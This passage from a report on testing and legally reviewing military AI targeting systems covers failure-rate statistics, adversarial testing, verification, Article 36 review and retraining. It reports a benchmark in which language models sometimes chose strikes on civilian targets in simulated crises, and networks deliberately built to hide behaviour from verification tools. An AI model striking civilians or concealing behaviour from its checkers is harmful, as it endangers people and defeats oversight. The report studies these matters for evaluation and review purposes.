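The same arithmetic applies when an army runs one model on 50 drones. If all 50 observe the same truck and the correlation between their errors is 0.5, their answers provide about as much evidence as two independent ones. Identical copies of an image classifier will normally give the same label to the same image, so an error on one drone will recur on every drone that observes a similar truck. Human observers also share training and prejudices, but they differ in experience and attention, and one of the 50 may identify the truck correctly. Agreement across the fleet is therefore only weak evidence that the label is right. Flying hours also overstate how much evidence the army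 has, because many of them repeat situations the model has already handled.

Combining different models may improve reliability less than it seems to. Engineers of critical software have long proposed that separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote, assuming that the versions will fail independently. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) reject this assumption in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They argue that experiments with such programs provide evidence against it, and that nobody could test it at the very low failure rates where it matters most. Targeting models trained on the same few images of an enemy launcher have an obvious common cause of failure.

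### Failures too rare to test for

Butler and Finelli mainly discuss software that must almost never fail, such as aircraft controls. A common requirement was a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, which implies an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. A single test unit would run for more than a million years on average before failing. With 10,000 units running at once, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

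Engineers hoped to avoid this by fixing each fault they found and extrapolating the improvement. Using data from an earlier experiment, Butler and Finelli calculated that one program would need 23 corrections to meet the requirement, and that finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) did a similar calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND research institute. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths ((1.96 / 0.2)²), which would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years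 for the same fleet. The table applies the same two calculations to higher failure rates.

| Failure rate | Trials without failure needed to show that the rate is lower | Trials needed to estimate the rate to within 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | about 9,600 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 96,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 960,000 |
| 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 8.8 billion miles |

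Most recognition errors fall in the upper rows. To reach 90% precision in the district of 1,000 vehicles, the system had to wrongly flag no more than about 0.1% of civilian vehicles. Testers could show this by running it on about 3,000 independent civilian vehicles and getting no false flags. Software can also process stored images far faster than a car can cover miles, but independent scenes in which someone knows the right answer are scarce.

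A test of modest size provides good evidence about common failures but poor evidence about rare ones. Suppose an army fears that its software will direct a missile at a crowded shelter once in 10,000 attacks. To be reasonably confident that the rate is lower, it would need about 30,000 independent trials without such an error, each realistic enough for the error to occur. By Kaur's method, someone who considers failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% equally likely should lower the chance of the higher rate only from 50% to 44% after 520 trials without a failure. If the two candidate rates were 1% and 0.5%, the same result would lower the chance of the higher rate to about 7%.

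### Why the trials must resemble the use

Every bound so far assumes that the test cases are like a random sample of the cases the system will meet. Kaur explains that without some such link between the test and use, a test with no failures places no upper limit on the failure rate in use. A system could fail only on a type of vehicle that makes up 0.01% of the test images and 99% of the traffic in the area of the attack. Shaya's radar network came close to this, as it was nearly perfect in familiar scenes and mostly wrong in unfamiliar ones. A bigger test in the familiar scenes would have measured the high score more precisely but would not have revealed the errors in unfamiliar scenes.

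Testers cannot collect a random sample of future attacks, because nobody has a list of them. They can approximate one for a recurring task, such as watching a known stretch of road. This is much harder for situations that are rare in peacetime and common in war, such as a column of families fleeing in farm vehicles or a school that has become a hospital. If the test data contain no such situations, the test cannot establish how the system will treat them, however many other images it includes.

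A measured failure rate applies in use only if the cases resemble those in the test, and an enemy who adapts can change the cases. A failure rate of 0.1% means that the system fails on one case in 1,000 when cases arrive as they did in the test. An opponent who discovers which kind of case causes the failure can produce such cases every day, so the system can fail much more often in use even if the measured rate was correct for the test.

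Armies also find it hard to correct their estimates once fighting begins, because they often do not learn what they hit. Kalra and Paddock, by contrast, could start from official counts of road deaths. Suppose an army strikes 200 vehicles that its software labelled as launchers, and investigators can identify the wreckage of 50, one of which was civilian. The error rate among those 50 is 2%, but across all 200 it could be anything from 0.5% to 75.5%, depending on how many of the 150 unidentified vehicles were civilian. The 2% would be a fair estimate if the 50 were typical, but investigators can more easily reach areas that their own side controls, where intelligence was probably also better. Strikes also provide no information about the launchers that the software missed.

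### Held-out images, simulation and live trials

The standard test uses held-out data, labelled images that developers set aside before training. It supports the bounds above for new images from the same source, as long as the developers did not also use those images to make design choices. If they try 50 versions of a model and keep the one with the best score, part of that score is luck, and they need a fresh set to measure the chosen version. They should also hold out whole scenes, since a random split puts images of the same car park in both the training and test sets. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of scene in the dataset.

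Simulation allows as many trials as the computers can run, including ones too dangerous to stage, such as a launcher parked beside a full school. A million independent runs without a failure support an upper bound of three in a million on the failure rate in simulation. That bound applies to the real world only if the simulator reproduces whatever causes errors there, and extra runs do not make it more faithful. Testers can check the simulator by staging some of its scenes for real. If the system errs in 2% of 200 simulated scenes and in 10% of the same scenes when staged, the simulated rate cannot be used to forecast the real one. The simulator may still be a good way to look for failures, because testers can vary fog, angle and cargo thousands of times and then stage the cases that went worst.

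Live trials include parts of the system that image tests leave out, such as a vibrating camera, a weak data link and a tired crew. They are expensive, so few are run. Forty independent runs without a failure support an upper bound on the failure rate of only about 7%, at 95% confidence. But a fault that affects one run in ten has a 98.5% chance of appearing at least once in 40, so a short trial is good for finding common faults. Its results apply to places and opponents like those on the range, where friendly soldiers play the enemy and follow a plan, and few if any civilians are present.

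### Testing by attack

In adversarial testing, a team tries to make the system fail, for example with painted vehicles, decoys or misleading text. A reproducible failure proves that the system can fail in that way, however many ordinary images it handles correctly. It does not establish how often an enemy would succeed in causing the same failure.

A failure to break the system is harder to interpret. Its significance depends on how often the same team breaks systems known to be weak and systems known to be sound. In Kaur's example, a team breaks 90% of weak systems and 10% of sound ones. If it fails to break a new system, the odds that the system is sound improve ninefold (0.9 / 0.1). A team that breaks 90% of weak systems and 85% of sound ones may appear just as skilled, but its failure improves the odds only by a factor of 1.5 (0.15 / 0.1). Testers can measure a team's success rate against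 weak systems by giving it a system with a known weakness. Kaur finds that AI laboratories often build such reference systems but almost never report the rate.

An expert who tries 100 paint schemes, basing each on the last one's results, has carried out one trial of an attack method rather than 100, because the attempts depend on one another. A second trial requires another team, or at least the same team starting over. All of this evidence applies only to opponents no more skilled, informed or patient than the testers.

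### What a mathematical proof covers

Formal verification replaces sampling with proof. In its most common form for image classifiers, a program takes one image, *x*\*, and tries to prove that the network gives the same label to every image *x* that differs from it by no more than a small amount ε:

‖*x* − *x*\*‖ ≤ ε.

For example, ε might allow each pixel's brightness to change by up to 1%. The proof covers every combination of such changes, which testers could never try one by one.

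Each proof concerns a single starting image. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a contest in which a typical problem consists of one network, one property to prove and a time limit. A tool earns ten points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, and it may run out of time without an answer. Proving that a network's labels for 100 images are stable therefore means solving 100 problems. A proof for one photograph of a truck does not cover a photograph of the same truck from the other side, which differs in almost every pixel. Nor does a proof establish that the label is correct, since a network can label a bus as a launcher and that label can still be stable.

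Proof is more useful for requirements that engineers can write as formulas, for example that a weapon's control program never releases a munition outside set coordinates. They cannot write such a requirement for recognizing a civilian bus in an image, because nobody can define a civilian bus as a formula over pixels.

The proof may also concern a slightly different network from the one in the weapon. Verification tools analyse the network as an exact mathematical function, but computers round numbers, and the result can depend on the order in which they add them. In a common number format, a computer that works out 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gets 0 instead of 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect such features of the computer they run on and change their behaviour accordingly. All the verification tools they tested missed the hidden behaviour.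 These networks were deliberately sabotaged, and ordinary rounding would usually do much less harm. Still, a supplier's proof holds in use only if it accounts for the hardware and software on which the army runs the network.

### Warnings about unfamiliar input

Since no test covers every situation, engineers also try to make systems detect when conditions differ from those tested. A detector of unfamiliar input is a second program that scores how much an image differs from the training data. If the score is too high, the system gives no label and refers the case to a person. Shaya's proposal to compare the sensor's angle with that of the nearest reference image is a simple version of such a detector.

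Developers can control how often such a detector raises a false alarm. If they set its threshold so that 5% of familiar images exceed it, about 5% of future images from the same source will too. They can't guarantee how many unfamiliar images it will catch, because they can measure this only on the kinds they thought to collect. A detector that catches 90% of images with fog or snow may miss a flooded road. It may also pass a truck carrying pipes, if each part of the image looks ordinary and only the label is wrong.

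Conformal prediction gives a firmer guarantee, but again only for familiar conditions. The system returns a list of labels instead of one, and the list contains the right label with a chosen probability, say 90%. Testers begin with 99 labelled images that were not used to train the model. For each image, they calculate how poorly the model rated the correct label, for example by subtracting that label's score from one. They sort the 99 results from smallest to largest and take the 90th as the cut-off. For a new image, the system does the same calculation for every possible label and lists those whose result is no higher than the cut-off.

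If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, the result for its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of falling among the first 90, in which case the list includes the correct label. This holds for any model, but a poor model returns long lists, and a list such as "launcher or bus" is a clear reason to look again. One tool in the verification competition used conformal prediction to handle larger networks, and Kaulen and colleagues note that it provides only probabilistic guarantees.

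The guarantee is an average over all images, so it may fail for a particular group. A system with 98% coverage could omit the right label for every ambulance if ambulances made up 1.5% of the images. The guarantee also doesn't ensure precision. With 98% coverage, about 20 of the 1,000 vehicles in the district could have lists that omit the right label. All 20 could be civilian trucks listed only as launchers, and they would outnumber the real launchers two to one. Testers can calibrate each type of vehicle separately if they have enough examples of every type.

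Images from the same scene also weaken the guarantee, because they make the position of the cut-off less certain. The size of this effect depends on where the cut-off lies. In an experiment with clustered documents, *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) found that the same 1,000 observations were equivalent to about 217 independent ones for a cut-off at the median and about 621 for one at the 95th percentile. A single effective sample size for a whole data set can therefore be misleading.

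### Language models that plan and recommend

Tests become harder to interpret when a language model works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with tools and memory. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and identifies eight testing assumptions that agents weaken. One is that repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process. Each step of an agent's work affects the next, so a small early difference can lead to a different plan, and two headquarters with the same data may receive different advice. The agent also chooses which sources to consult, so testers no longer fully control its inputs. If it remembers earlier work, it may behave somewhat differently a month after testing.

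Richard and colleagues conclude that tests can still support narrow claims, such as those about a bounded mission and the measured spread between runs. They base this on public documents and reasoning about how agents work, and ran no experiments of their own.

A measured failure rate also depends on what testers count as one trial. Kaur cites Anthropic's safety report on Claude 2. The model gave a response judged more harmful than a reference refusal on 4 of 328 test prompts, which implies a rate between 0.3% and 3.1% per prompt. But Anthropic collected five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the risk from a single response, which is what a user receives.

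*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, October 2025) is a benchmark that directly examined the targeting decisions of three general-purpose models, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. Each model went through 30 simulated crises, 90 in all, set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. In each simulation, one model controlled all six fictional nations for 14 turns. Each nation could choose up to three actions per turn from a list of 30, which included five strikes on military targets, five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations.

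| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation (95% range) | Simulations with at least one civilian strike |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 (2.03–4.91) | about two-thirds |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 (0.41–2.59) | about one-third |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 (0.11–1.69) | about one-sixth |

The number of civilian strikes showed a statistically significant difference only between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5, and did not differ significantly by region. Drinkall also gave each strike on a civilian or dual-use target a casualty figure based on past attacks. The average figure rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

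LLaMA-3.1's strikes on civilian targets were concentrated in some simulations. The six nations could make up to 252 choices in a simulation (6 × 14 × 3), so the model chose a civilian target about 1.4% of the time if its nations used all their actions, and more often if they used fewer. If those strikes had occurred independently, about 97% of its simulations would have contained at least one, but only two-thirds did. The useful sample for each model is therefore closer to 30 simulations than to the 7,560 possible choices. With 30 simulations, an observed share of one-sixth is compatible with a true share of about 6% to 35%, and an observed share of two-thirds is compatible with a true share of about 47% to 83%.

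The benchmark shows that all three models sometimes chose to strike a target plainly described as civilian, and that models given identical instructions can differ considerably. It does not measure whether they can recognise a hospital, because the list named each target. Its percentages also cannot be used as forecasts for real operations. Drinkall acknowledges that the prompts and the list of actions probably influenced the results, and that offering strikes as half of the actions may have encouraged aggression. The simulations left out random events and uncertain information, and the casualty figures were rough averages meant only to compare models. No officer reviewed the choices, and military suppliers may adapt their models in ways that change this behaviour. OpenAI and Google have since released much newer models. An army could still use the method before buying a system, by running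 the candidate model with its own instructions and a realistic list of options, then changing the wording to see whether the civilian strikes disappear.

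## Legal review and systems that change after approval

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to assess the legality of a new weapon before they use it. This assessment, called a weapons review, is often where test results first have legal consequences, but a test report describes only one version of a system at one time. The procedure suits a rifle or a shell, which changes little after approval, but a learned model may change every month, sometimes without its users' knowledge, so the system in use may no longer be the one the lawyers approved.

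### What Article 36 requires

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether its use would "in some or all circumstances" violate the Protocol or any other international law that binds the state. Buchan (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that a weapon that would be unlawful in all circumstances must stay out of service, and that the reviewer must restrict the use of one that would be unlawful only in some. For example, a reviewer could allow an autonomous incendiary weapon to attack empty vehicles and structures but not people. Reviewers consider the weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse.

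The words "in some circumstances" matter most for recognition software. The system in the earlier example supported lawful strikes at a remote site, but not in a district where launchers were rare. A reviewer can't sensibly approve or reject such a system without specifying where and how the army may use it.

The Protocol has more than 170 parties, but a 2019 count cited by Buchan found fewer than 20 countries known to conduct reviews. States usually keep reviews secret, so the true number may be higher. Membership of the Protocol is a poor indicator of whether a state conducts reviews. The United States and Israel have not joined, yet both conduct them. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. At talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva in September 2026, Ukraine's delegate said that some states outside the Protocol have effective procedures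 and some parties have none, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

The ICRC also derives a duty to review weapons from Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, under which states must respect IHL and ensure respect for it. Buchan agrees that Article 1 requires a review before a weapon enters service, even for states that are not party to the Protocol. But this duty is narrower than the one in Article 36, which applies from the first study of a weapon and covers all international law binding on the state.

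A state that buys a weapon must do its own legal review and can't rely on the opinion of the manufacturer or another state. This matters for AI because the supplier may have tested its model in places or with sensors very different from the buyer's.

### Whether decision support needs a review

Article 36 clearly covers a missile with built-in recognition software, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers the same software on an analyst's screen. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so it would review the software only if it is part of one. The Netherlands and Switzerland include a targeting sensor in the review of a missile system if the sensor is a critical component. Buchan treats Israel's entire Iron Dome air defence as a weapon system, because an unbroken chain connects detecting a rocket to intercepting it.

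Most decision-support software does not launch strikes itself, since a person decides whether to attack the targets it lists. It may still be a "means of warfare", which a definition quoted by Buchan describes as equipment that is not a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of the force using it. Buchan concludes that this definition covers Lavender and Gospel, Israeli systems that propose people and buildings as targets, even though humans make the final decisions. It would not cover software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate. Klaudia Klonowska, another legal scholar, argues that decision-support systems are at least methods of warfare, which Article 36 also covers.

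The case for reviewing software that informs targeting decisions is strong, because if it mislabels a bus, the bus can be bombed just as if a missile had made the error. It is harder to decide which systems the review should cover. One test that Buchan quotes would cover any surveillance system that collects and processes information used in targeting, which, read literally, could include a weather satellite. A narrower test would cover software that identifies, ranks or describes particular people or objects as targets, or that estimates the civilian harm from striking them. It would include a general-purpose language model once a headquarters uses it for such work, even if the supplier never sold it as military equipment.

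A state that rejects this reading still has to take precautions in each attack. But without a review, the first lawyer to examine the software may do so while advising on a strike that is awaiting approval.

### How test results reach the reviewer

The developer usually tests the system first, then a military test organisation runs its own trials and writes a report for the reviewing lawyer. Buchan notes that reviewers don't have to be engineers but must understand the training process, the test results and the likely effects well enough to judge them. Some states have standing committees that include technical experts, while others consult experts case by case. The law permits a commander to conduct a review with a legal adviser, though Buchan doubts the two would have the technical knowledge to review a complex AI system.

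The lawyer can learn very little from a single accuracy figure. The table lists the main questions a useful test report would answer, based on the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions.

| Question | Legal purpose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How many of the flagged objects will be real targets in the intended area? | Distinction | Error rates and an estimate of how common targets are there |
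| Which protected people or objects does the system confuse with targets? | Distinction and precautions | Separate error rates for groups such as ambulances and buses |
| How wrong are its estimates of civilian harm, and in which direction? | Proportionality | Past estimates compared with investigated strikes |
| Which places, sensors and enemy tactics did the tests leave out? | Conditions on use | A description of the tested conditions |
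| Can the crew stop or restrict it in time? | Precautions | Trials with real crews and data links |
| Will the army use exactly the version that the testers examined? | Validity of the approval | A record of the model, its settings and its data sources |

The reviewer then has to turn these answers into conditions for use. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can give commands a checklist so that they deploy the vehicle only where it works. A crew can check the weather and the speed, but it has no way to check whether a scene "resembles the training data", so that condition would be much less useful.

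Good results do not always satisfy a reviewer. Buchan argues that if nobody can explain why a system distinguishes well between civilians and combatants, its compliance may be "more luck than judgement". On this view, the technical experts have to show that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewer may limit it to defensive use or stable environments, require direct human control, or reject it. An explanation is valuable mainly because it helps predict how the system will behave in conditions the tests didn't cover. A reviewer could reasonably approve an unexplained system only for conditions that the tests covered thoroughly.

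### Testing duties in the United States and the United Kingdom

The main American rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Testers must show that a weapon functions as anticipated in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. The weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intends, or else stop or request further instructions. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* adds that a separate directive, 2311.01, governs the legal review. Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

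Directive 3000.09 also requires engineers to run regression tests after operational testing, to check whether later changes have damaged anything that used to work, particularly safety features. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a system must be tested again if machine learning changes how it operates. An approved weapon can also need new approval from senior officials if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially.

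These rules are under revision. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. This set the deadline at 3 September. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending. CSIS wants the revised directive to treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, which would extend the testing rules to much decision-support software. A U.S. Senate bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, would write planning and oversight processes for buying autonomous weapons and military AI into federal law.

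The Pentagon gave more detailed instructions on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems in DoD Manual 5000.101, issued in December 2024, and on testing during development in a guidebook of February 2025. Applying them requires staff, but in May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink from 94 people to about 46. He called much of its work redundant and expected to save more than $300 million a year. The armed services run most of the trials, while this office approves their plans for major programmes and reports independently to Congress, so the cut mainly weakens the outside check on tests. Nobody has measured its effect on the quality of targeting software, but it came as more systems were arriving that need retesting after every update.

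The United Kingdom's main instrument is Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. It covers AI throughout defence, including decision support, from planning to retirement, and puts into practice five principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. The principle on reliability requires the ministry to keep testing whether a system performs within acceptable limits, especially if it learns over time or moves to a new context. JSP 936 also requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers who are accountable for the responsible use of AI.

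British weapons reviews predate JSP 936. The Ministry of Defence stated in 2016 that any change in a system's use or capability triggers another review, and that it reviews equipment bought abroad even if the seller's government has already done so. The British rules cover more kinds of software than the American directive, but the directive is more specific about testing against an opponent who adapts. Neither sets a maximum error rate, so testers and reviewers must decide what is good enough for each use.

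### Four ways a system changes

Periodic retraining is the easiest change to control. The developer collects new images, trains a new version away from the fighting, tests it and releases it under a new version number. But retraining can alter almost every parameter in the network, including those behind answers that were already right. D'Amour and colleagues found that even a different random seed can change some of a network's answers.

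In theatre, an analyst may lower a threshold or reword a request to a vision-language model, or a contractor may train a model for an hour on 200 pictures of a new type of camouflage. Such tuning can take effect the same afternoon, and the unit may have no labelled pictures of local civilian vehicles to test it on. Small adjustments can have large effects. In the earlier example, lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 tripled the number of civilian trucks labelled as launchers, without any change to the model.

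A few systems might keep learning during a mission. A drone that learns in flight adjusts the model it uses to recognise targets, whereas updating its record of where it is or where a target has moved leaves that model unchanged. Two drones that take off with identical software may land with different, untested models. An opponent could also try to influence the learning, for example by driving decoys past the drone for hours. Buchan notes that some commentators call such systems "unpredictable by design".

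Changes can also come from outside without announcement. A satellite company may compress its images differently, a phone network may record locations less precisely, or a supplier may replace the language model behind an online service. The army's own program keeps the same version number while its output changes. Testing the system on the same 1,000 stored images every night would probably reveal a replaced image classifier, because some labels would differ from the night before. It would not reveal the new compression, because the stored images still use the old compression. To detect that, the army has to monitor the incoming data or regularly photograph vehicles it has already identified. Contracts can also require suppliers to give notice of changes and keep the old version available.

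### An update that improves the average

Suppose a developer retrains a model and its accuracy on 1,000 test images rises from 95% to 96%. The new version looks slightly better, but the scores do not show which images it gets right. The figures below give one possible breakdown.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 920 | 30 | 950 |
| Old version wrong | 40 | 10 | 50 |
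| Total | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |

The update corrects 40 of the 50 old errors but introduces 30 new ones in cases that used to be right, for a net gain of ten. The same two scores could result from any number of new errors between zero (if the update corrects ten old ones) and 40 (if it corrects all 50).

The 30 images that the old version classified correctly and the new one gets wrong make up three-quarters of the new version's errors. A crew that has learned which kinds of image the old version misclassified would double-check answers that are now mostly correct and trust these 30 wrong ones. The legal problem is worse if the errors share a cause. If the test set contains 30 ambulances and the old version classified them all correctly, the new one could classify every ambulance as a military vehicle and still score 96%.

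This result is also only weak evidence that the new version is better. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least as large as the one between 40 repairs and 30 breakages would arise by chance about one time in four, even if the images were independent.

Testers should therefore compare the two versions image by image and report the broken cases separately. A regression test that covers only safety features, such as whether the weapon stops on command, would miss all 30 broken cases. A stricter rule might bar any update that breaks more than a set number of cases involving protected objects, however much the overall score improves. The developer may then have to give up some of the 40 repairs to avoid breaking the most dangerous cases.

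### When approvals become training labels

Retraining needs labelled images, and a busy headquarters produces labels every day as analysts approve or reject suggested targets. The system can save each decision as the correct answer for the next round of training. This is cheap and quick, but the analyst has usually seen the machine's suggestion first, so the label may not be an independent judgement.

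Suppose a system flags 1,000 vehicles, of which 700 are launchers and 300 are civilian trucks. Analysts approve all the launchers but, through haste and automation bias, also approve half of the trucks. Those 150 trucks enter the training data labelled as launchers. If the army measures performance by how often analysts agree with the system, it will record 85%, although only 70% of the flags are correct.

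The retrained model now gives higher scores to trucks of that kind. In the next round, it again flags 700 launchers and 300 trucks, but the analysts reject only a quarter of the trucks because of the higher scores. Agreement rises to 92.5%, while the share of correct flags is still 70%. The records appear to show steady improvement, but agreement has risen only because the analysts now share more of the model's mistakes.

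The feedback loop also leaves out everything the system did not flag. If the system misses a launcher, no analyst sees the image, so no label corrects the mistake. Strike results do not reliably correct errors either, because armies often cannot establish what they hit.

An army can weaken the feedback loop by getting some labels independently. It could send a random sample of images, both flagged and unflagged, to analysts who do not see the model's answer. It could also give greater weight to cases that investigators have confirmed on the ground, and keep a separate test set that contains no labels from the system's users. Blind labelling takes time from analysts, who are scarce, but it is the only one of these measures that can reveal missed targets soon after the system misses them.

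### When a change calls for new tests or a new review

Article 36 covers only "new" weapons, means and methods. In Buchan's view, an existing system becomes new if it undergoes a material change, so a state has no duty to review it continuously. Giving software that passively defends a state's own networks the ability to attack the enemy's would be a material change, but making a drone lighter to save fuel would not. Buchan also holds that a state must review a system again when the state's legal obligations change. Australia goes further and plans, in its guide to weapons reviews, to extend the review of autonomous weapons across their whole life, including service in the field.

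Both of Buchan's examples are easy to judge because an engineer can describe the change in words. A retrained recognition model may have the same purpose, sensors and list of targets as before, and differ only in which trucks it mistakes for launchers. Nobody can decide whether that difference is material without testing for it, so new tests have to come before the decision about a new review.

In the Geneva negotiations, the December 2025 draft (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025) called for states to review modifications with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. In September 2026 the British delegation preferred "material" as the threshold because the term was more familiar to weapons reviewers. The chair used that word throughout the revised draft and told delegates that terms such as "substantially" were unhelpfully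 ambiguous, according to a United Nations transcript of 3 September. "Material" is not much clearer when applied to a retrained model, but it can be made clearer if the original approval lists the results it depends on.

A workable practice would be to test the system automatically after every change, including changes to thresholds, prompts and data sources. Lawyers would review it again if the results fell outside the limits in the approval. They would also review it, whatever the results, before it was given a new type of target or sensor, or permission to fire without a human decision.

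The most difficult case is an unchanged system used in a new place. By Buchan's standard, moving a model from a desert to a town does not make it a new weapon. But its accuracy may collapse there, as the accuracy of Shaya's radar network did in unfamiliar scenes. The conditions of the first approval have to cover this risk. If the approval covered only desert use, someone must request another assessment for the town. This depends on commanders and their legal advisers knowing the conditions. Several experts raised this need at a 2023 meeting in Australia, according to a report quoted by Buchan.

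### Freezing, pre-approved limits and continuous review

Delays in updating a targeting system matter more when an enemy changes tactics every few weeks. In a hypothetical case for comparing the options, new camouflage appears every 21 days and reduces the share of launchers that the system detects from 95% to 60%. Collecting images and retraining take seven days, and a full round of tests and legal review takes another 56.

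If the model is frozen, the army changes nothing without a complete new review. The test evidence therefore still applies to the software in use, and crews have time to learn its weaknesses. But an update would arrive only after 63 days, just as the enemy introduced its third further change of camouflage. Until then, the system would miss an average of 40% of launchers instead of 5%, and the missed launchers could fire on soldiers and towns. Units may lower the threshold to compensate, so an army that freezes the model must also freeze the settings and accept the missed targets.

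Reviewers can speed up updates by deciding in advance which changes are allowed, how engineers must test them and what results the updated system must achieve. The US Food and Drug Administration can similarly approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes to an AI medical device, and updates that follow the plan need no new application. A plan for a targeting system might let the developer add new images of approved target types but not new target types. It might also require the developer to keep the rate of false flags below a fixed limit and to restore the old version if a problem appears. If testing starts on day seven of a 21-day cycle and takes two days, the update is ready on day nine and useful for the remaining 12 days.

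If each update may fail on up to 1% of the cases that its predecessor got right, then after ten updates the system could fail on almost 10% of the cases that the original version got right. Engineers should therefore compare every update with the version the lawyers reviewed, as well as with the latest one. Repeated testing also makes it more likely that an unsafe update will pass by chance. If each unsafe update has a 5% chance of passing, there is about a 64% chance that at least one of 20 will pass (1 − 0.95^20). Fresh test images reduce the risk that developers tailor updates to a familiar test, but someone has to collect and label them during the war.

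Continuous review adds a lawyer's judgement to each update. If this takes two more days, the update is ready on day 11 and leaves ten useful days. The lawyer may notice a problem that the limits do not cover, such as refugees beginning to use the same trucks as the enemy. Continuous review mainly requires skilled staff. An army that updates ten systems every three weeks would make about 170 updates a year, and spending three working days on each would occupy between two and three full-time reviewers, in addition to the testers. A large state could employ them if it could find lawyers with the right knowledge, but this would be much harder for the many states with no known review procedure. A reviewer who sees passing scores week after week may also begin to approve updates without much thought.

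Pre-approved limits seem the best basis for routine retraining, with a lawyer examining a sample of updates and every result close to a limit. Tuning in theatre can follow the same rules if the unit has access to the test data. If a model learns during a mission, nobody can test the new version before it affects a strike, so freezing the recognition model from launch to landing is the only one of the three options that keeps the test evidence valid.

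### The Geneva clause on real-time learning

A December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts, in which states discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, included a clause on systems that change after approval. Under this clause, states should ensure that a weapon cannot "significantly" change its own mission parameters without human intervention, and this expressly included changes that result from machine learning in real time. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports concern at a January meeting about the word "significantly" and about systems that receive continuous updates.

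A clause on mission parameters remained in the text almost to the end. In August, the ICRC urged states in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) to keep all four measures of human control in paragraph 36 of the July draft. On 4 September, hours before the group finished its work, Türkiye said it understood paragraph 36(d) to permit autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a person had already authorised, according to a United Nations transcript. The group adopted its final report by consensus that day, as its chair later confirmed in a session recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It is unclear from Türkiye's statement whether the adopted wording kept the explicit mention of real-time machine learning. The report is not a treaty, so the clause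 does not bind states by itself.

What a rule against systems changing their mission parameters without human intervention covers depends on what counts as a mission parameter. Suppose a commander authorises a drone to attack rocket launchers in one district until noon, and the drone's model changes in flight so that it begins to classify trucks carrying pipes as launchers. On a narrow reading, the parameters are the type of target, the area and the time, and none of them has changed. A broader reading also includes the learned pattern by which the drone recognises a launcher, which has changed. Only the broader reading would cover this change, which could lead the drone to attack a civilian truck.

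## What commanders can know and limit

A weapons review can set conditions on a system's use, but these protect civilians only if they reach the person who plans the attack. That person may never see the test report, and may have only a score on a screen, a training course and a page of restrictions to decide where, when and for how long to rely on the system.

### What reaches the commander

Suppose testers find that a recognition system wrongly flags 2% of 1,000 civilian vehicles. They also report that all the images came from farmland in the dry season, that the camera looked steeply down, and that only 15 of the vehicles were ambulances. The reviewing lawyer approves the system for open terrain in daylight. An instructor tells the crews that it is 98% accurate. In the operations room, the screen shows a box around a vehicle, the word "launcher" and the figure 0.94. Each person had a sensible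 reason to shorten the message, but a commander who does not know that the system was tested only on dry-season images has no reason to question its accuracy when it rains.

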